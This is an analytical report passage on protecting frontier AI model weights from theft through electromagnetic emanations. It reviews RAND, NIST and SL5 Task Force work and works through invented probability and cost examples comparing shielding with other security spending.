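In August 2026 RAND proposed reaching SL5 sooner by building a facility that does much less. This secure inference data centre would run trained models but not train new ones. Its software would stay fixed, it would have few connections, and very few people could enter. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses.

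RAND's summary emphasises strict partitions between systems, one-way data links and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. It doesn't mention emanations, which suggests that shielding is not what makes the design new or difficult. The omission doesn't mean RAND considers emanations harmless, because RAND describes the buildings as SL5 facilities, and its 2024 definition of SL5 already called for protection equivalent to a government intelligence facility.

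The choice between the two designs affects the cost of shielding more than the choice between 80 and 100 decibels does. A developer following the Task Force's draft would shield its training clusters and the offices that connect to them. A government that only needs a secure copy of a finished model for its own analysts could shield one small building, but a thief could still take the weights from the training cluster before the finished model reached that building.

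### What other standards leave out

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It finds that the standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls except for classified environments, and it counts this among the key gaps.

The Foundation for American Innovation's near-term recommendations nevertheless include nothing on emanations. It advises developers to start from a proven set of government controls, restrict access to the saved copies of a model that accumulate during training, isolate the networks that manage the hardware, and plan their response to incidents such as stolen weights. This order is sensible because each saved copy is a portable version of the model, and a thief who can download one doesn't need to capture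 emanations.

The US government's guidance is still at an early stage. In July 2026 the standards agency NIST published a draft threat analysis for AI data centres, written jointly with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Guo and Tomlinson observe that the field lacks established standards. They cover only the computing environment, where they mention side channels as a risk when several customers share hardware, and as a way for credentials to leak from the small controllers that manage servers. They don't discuss emanations. Shielding would belong in a parallel project, to which they leave the building, its power and cooling, its staff and its supply chain.

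That project may draw on the Task Force's work. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 that covers secure work areas and emanation protection for frontier AI data centres. The programme also lists a CAISI framework for data-centre security standards and a RAND standard for SL3. If NIST adopts something like AI705, developers would have a government reference for shielding that doesn't depend on classified information. But a workshop talk is far from a requirement, and developers building data centres this winter can't wait for one.

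### No public promises from developers

No frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to emanation protection. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, contributed to the SL5 draft, but its acknowledgements state that contributing doesn't imply endorsement.

Developers' published promises are much more general. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that every policy it reviewed commits the developer to protecting weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as its models become more capable. A developer could keep that promise without shielding. Some policies have also excluded the attackers most likely to use emanations. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy, since replaced, that covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques.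 That leaves out a state programme that sets up a receiver outside a particular data centre, because it is plainly targeting that site.

Developers may be doing more than they disclose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, though its full-time employees and board can read the complete text. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold sensor locations or a list of unshielded rooms, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a building meets a published shielding standard. A spy who learns that a wall blocks 100 decibels still has to get a signal through it. A developer could name the standard, say which kinds of room it covers and have an outside specialist confirm the measurements, without publishing a floor plan.

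## A worked example: dividing a developer's security budget

Shielding gains value as a developer closes the other theft routes, and a calculation that includes prices can show when to buy it. The probabilities below are all invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose two developers each face one determined attacker over the four years that their AI hardware stays useful. Developer A has ordinary security, while Developer B has spent years approaching SL5.

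| Chance that the route works | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 30% | 2% |
| Network | 40% | 2% |
| Supply chain | 20% | 2% |
| Emanations | 2% | 2% |

If the attacker tries every route, and success on one doesn't depend on success on another, the weights stay safe only if all four attempts fail:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × (1 − p4)

For A this gives 67.1%, and completely closing the emanation route lowers it to 66.4%, a drop of 0.67 percentage points. For B the chance falls from 7.8% to 5.9%, a drop of 1.88 points. B gains 2.8 times as much from the same measure because shielding helps only when the defenses on every other route would have held, which happens 94% of the time at B but only 34% of the time at A.

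The benefit of the alternatives differs far more between the two companies. Halving the network risk would take 11 points off A's total, 16 times as much as shielding would, but 0.94 points off B's, half as much as shielding would.

### An attacker who picks one route

Attacks cost money and a failed attempt may alert the developer, so some attackers will try only the most promising route. The chance of theft is then the largest number in the column. Shielding doesn't lower that chance for A, whose attacker uses the network, or for B, whose attacker can switch from emanations to another route with the same 2% chance.

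Suppose B cuts its other three risks to 0.5% each. The attacker turns to emanations and still has a 2% chance of success. The extra spending therefore achieves nothing until B also shields its building, which is the reason for the demand to close every route.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares it to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Someone who controls the whole wall should raise every stretch together, so each extra foot of height costs the sum of raising all the stretches by a foot. Adding emanations to the list of routes therefore makes each further step in security more expensive, and B may reasonably choose a lower level of security than it otherwise would.

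Varian was mainly interested in walls with several builders, and extended work the economist Jack Hirshleifer did in 1983. No builder gains by building higher than the one who cares least. Emanation protection has several builders too. A developer may rent its hall from a landlord and buy its processors from a chip company, and both lose less than the developer if someone steals the weights. Varian finds that making a party pay for any failure doesn't generally solve this problem, but making it pay only when it falls below a set standard of care does. A published shielding standard could set that level in leases and purchase contracts.

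Which formula fits better depends on the attacker the developer plans for. An ordinary state operation, with the $10 million that RAND assumes, may well have to choose among theft routes. A top-priority operation, with up to $1 billion, can try many routes at once, so the first formula fits it better.

### When emanations need another breach first

Both calculations treat emanations as a route of their own, but a stolen key or a covert channel is useful only together with another breach. For the covert channel, let b be the chance that the attacker compromises a suitable machine, c the chance that the weights then leave over the network, and r the chance that radio works where the network fails:

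chance of theft = b × (c + (1 − c) × r)

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker compromises a machine (b) | 60% | 10% |
| Weights leave over the network (c) | 90% | 10% |
| Radio works where the network fails (r) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of theft | 54.6% | 1.9% |
| Chance of theft with perfect shielding | 54.0% | 1.0% |

Shielding now removes 0.6 points at A and 0.9 at B, a narrower gap than before. That is about 1% of the risk at A but nearly half at B. The shares differ because B limits outgoing data. Without that limit, c would be 90% at B too, and shielding would remove only 0.1 points.

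Because of this dependence, B could instead spend the money on making machines harder to compromise. Halving the chance that anyone compromises a machine would remove 0.95 points, slightly more than shielding would, and would also protect against sabotage.

### What the defences cost

Published prices for shielding are old and describe other kinds of building. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) lists factors to multiply by the price of an ordinary office building. The factor is 1.00 for a secure room that needs shielding and 0.30 for one that needs only soundproofing. At the sample price of $252.40 per square foot, the difference is about $177 per square foot. In the same sample, security staff to supervise the construction cost $227 per square foot, more than the shielding would have.

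That figure may not cover the strictest shielding. The In Compliance Magazine article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that the intelligence community's standard construction uses metal foil between layers of drywall. This construction falls short of NSA 94-106, the specification that the draft SL5 standard applies to racks. Meeting NSA 94-106 requires a shield on all six sides, with special doors and filters.

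The cost of protecting buildings against the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) of a nuclear explosion provides a second comparison, because a sealed metal box with filtered cables keeps signals in as well as out. *EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts*, an engineering chapter, lists the similarity in shielding and common hardening among its topics. Caruso (2015) told a congressional hearing that EMP protection for 44,000 square feet at a private control centre finished in 2014 cost about $8 million, or $182 per square foot.

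The most detailed public estimate, IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), is much older. It priced a welded steel shield for a new 12,000-square-foot military communications building at just over $1 million, or about $85 per square foot. Consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since then. The engineers had planned separate designs for 30, 60 and 100 decibels of shielding but drew up only one, because the thinnest steel that was practical to weld on site was already good enough for 100. A developer that relaxes the draft's 100-decibel figure may therefore save little on a welded room. However, the 1980 design only had to work up to 100 megahertz, while the draft's rack specification goes up to 10 gigahertz, where smaller gaps leak.

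| Item | Date of figure | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding a secure room | 2012 | about $177 per square foot |
| EMP shield in a new building | 2014 | about $182 per square foot |
| Welded EMP shield in a new building | 1980 | about $85 per square foot |
| Security staff during construction | 2012 | $227 per square foot |
| Insider programme at an AI developer | none found | none found |
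| Isolated network at an AI developer | none found | none found |
| Supplier checks at an AI developer | none found | none found |

Shielding a hall 100 metres by 50 metres, or about 54,000 square feet, would cost roughly $10 million at either of the two recent figures. Doubling this to allow for inflation and the many openings needed for power and cooling gives $20 million for the room. MIRI's estimate for rack enclosures, which was below 1% of the racks' price, adds up to $19 million for 1,000 racks. The room and enclosures together would therefore cost about $40 million.

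Scaling by the value of the project instead of floor area gives a much larger sum. BEST EMP Solutions' *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, a vendor's page, quotes two estimates of the cost of building in protection against electromagnetic attack, 3% to 4% and 5% to 10%. Protection for Caruso's building cost 8% of the whole project, which is within the second range. For a hall with $4 billion of hardware, 3% to 10% would be $120 million to $400 million. Floor area is probably the better guide because a shield's price depends on its surface and openings, not on the value of the processors inside. A real bid for a shielded AI hall could settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one.

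Prices for the other defences are missing. Nevo gives a single total of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities and doesn't divide it between guards, networks, suppliers and shielding.

### What the developer loses in research speed

For many security measures, slower work is a bigger expense than equipment. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, nobody may write and run code interactively on machines inside a Weight Enclave, because all code must first be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites may become infeasible. As a speculative workaround, they suggest carrying each day's training updates between sites on physical media. Thiergart gave no figure for how much strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity.

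The price of idle computers gives a rough lower bound. The research group Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large American AI data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. The hall in this example would use about 100 megawatts and so cost about $850 million a year. A rule that wasted 1% of its computing would cost $8.5 million a year, or $34 million over four years, almost as much as the shielding. A 5% loss would cost $170 million over the same period. These sums leave out researchers' salaries and any lost lead over competitors, which could be worth far more.

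Shielding does well on this measure. Technicians have to open and reseal heavier doors, and staff can't use wireless devices, but the researchers' code runs as fast as before. The comparison could therefore favour shielding at a developer that has already made the easy improvements and would have to slow its research to get more protection from insiders.

### Comparing what each dollar buys

By the first formula, perfect shielding priced at $40 million costs about $60 million per percentage point of risk removed for A and about $21 million for B. Without prices for the other defences, we can usefully compare the most a developer could pay for each one before shielding became better value.

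| Measure | Points removed at A | Most A should pay | Points removed at B | Most B should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the network risk | 11.0 | $653 million | 0.94 | $20 million |
| Halve the insider risk | 7.1 | $420 million | 0.94 | $20 million |
| Halve the supply-chain risk | 4.1 | $245 million | 0.94 | $20 million |

These limits include lost research time. Developer A could accept a 5% slowdown to halve its insider risk and still have $250 million left for the programme itself. For Developer B, even a 1% slowdown would exceed the limit, so shielding would be the better purchase.

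If the attacker needs to compromise a machine first, B's decision is much closer. Shielding then costs about $44 million per point, and B could pay up to $42 million to halve the chance of a compromise. B would need actual price quotes to choose between shielding and preventing compromises.

### Is a point of risk worth the money?

A ranking doesn't tell a developer whether to buy even the best item on the list. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed the standard economic model for that decision. A firm that spends z on security gains

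(v − S) × L − z

where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the spending, S is the chance with it, and L is the loss from a breach times the chance that anyone attacks. The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

Shielding is closer to a yes-or-no purchase, so it is worth buying if the reduction in the probability of theft, multiplied by the loss from a theft, exceeds the price. This example assumes an attack is certain, so spending $40 million on shielding is worthwhile at A only if a theft would cost more than about $6 billion, and at B only if it would cost more than about $2.1 billion.

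The model is best known for the rule of thumb that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. Gordon and Loeb proved this for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, and *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, notes that mathematicians have extended the rule to many other curves. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50%. After relaxing one technical condition, Willemson found cases that justify spending arbitrarily close to 100%.

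The rule suits shielding badly in any case. It assumes that there is no fixed starting cost and that even a small sum buys some protection, but half an enclosure does not block half the signal. The model also covers only one threat, over one period, to a firm that cares only about average losses. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, where people will reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the worst outcome.

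Frontier weights may be such an asset, and the developer doesn't bear the whole loss. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor for use in wartime, which wouldn't affect the company's peacetime profits. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Suppose a theft would cost B $1 billion and the whole country $20 billion. Shielding would be worth $376 million to the country but only $19 million to B, so B would refuse to pay $40 million for it. A government would therefore have a reason to require the shielding or share its cost.

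### Paying at construction or refitting later

IAPS agrees that security features cost less to build in from the start than to add later, but that doesn't settle how likely the need must be to justify spending early.

IIT Research Institute compared the cost of shielding the same building during construction and as a refit. The refit cost about 50% more if the builders removed and replaced the interior walls, and about twice as much as shielding during construction if they worked around them. A completely new shielded building would have cost about $100,000 less than the refit with replaced walls. The estimates quoted by BEST EMP Solutions show a wider gap between new and existing buildings. In one estimate, a refit costs 10% to 20% as much as the facility itself, and in the other it costs more than 30%.

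Idle hardware adds to the cost of a refit. Epoch AI's figures put the cost of a 100-megawatt hall at about $16 million a week. Accenture's *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* (2026) estimates that a year's delay to a hall of this size defers more than $1 billion of revenue, or over $19 million a week, although not all deferred revenue is lost.

Consider three choices for the room alone, since a developer can buy shielded racks with its next hardware:

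- Do nothing now. A later refit costs $40 million, twice the price in a new building, and eight idle weeks cost another $128 million.
- Spend $5 million on a modest provision, such as a steel floor that nobody could install under working racks, and openings ready for filtered cables. Finishing the shield later costs $20 million and one idle week, or $36 million in all.
- Build the complete shield now for $20 million.

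The $5 million and the idle weeks are assumptions. In the 1980 study, a welded steel floor added about $100,000, a tenth of the price of the full shield, so it seems plausible that a floor and some prepared openings would cost a quarter of the full price.

If q is the chance that the developer will need SL5 in this building, the provision is worth buying when its price is less than q times what it saves later:

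q > 5 / (168 − 36), or about 4%

The complete shield becomes the cheapest choice when q exceeds 15/36, or about 42%.

| Chance of needing SL5 | Do nothing now | Modest provision | Complete shield now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3 million | $6 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $17 million | $9 million | $20 million |
| 25% | $42 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| 50% | $84 million | $23 million | $20 million |

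If the need arose in three years and the developer discounted future costs by 10% a year, the two thresholds would rise to about 5% and 55%.

Waiting for a hardware replacement changes the result much more. The hall would be empty then anyway, so the idle weeks would add no cost, and the provision would be worth its cost only if q exceeded 25%. But the next replacement may be years away, so a developer that accepts the SL5 Task Force's six-month target should use the lower threshold.

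Developers' own forecasts suggest a chance well above 4%. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, quoted by Thiergart and colleagues, thinks AI may be one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. A company that believes this should pay for the provision unless it would refuse SL5 even when that happens, perhaps because of the lost research speed.

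### The inputs that matter most

The chance of theft through emanations has the largest effect on B's decision. If it is 0.2% instead of 2%, shielding costs B about $213 million per point of risk removed. If it is 10%, shielding costs about $4 million per point. Either figure is possible, because RAND's experts disagree and there are no measurements from full halls. The price of the shield is also uncertain. If it is $400 million instead of $40 million, B's cost again rises to $213 million per point.

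The emanation estimate hardly matters for A. Even if it were 10%, shielding would remove only 3.4 points, and halving any of the other three risks would remove more.

A developer could reduce some of this uncertainty before construction starts. It could measure the signals from one loaded rack, ask builders for bids with and without shielding, and have one research team work under the stricter rules for a few months to see how much they slow it down. It will still have to rely on judgement for the other routes' chances of success and the chance that it will need SL5 at all, so it should check whether doubling or halving those estimates would change its decision.
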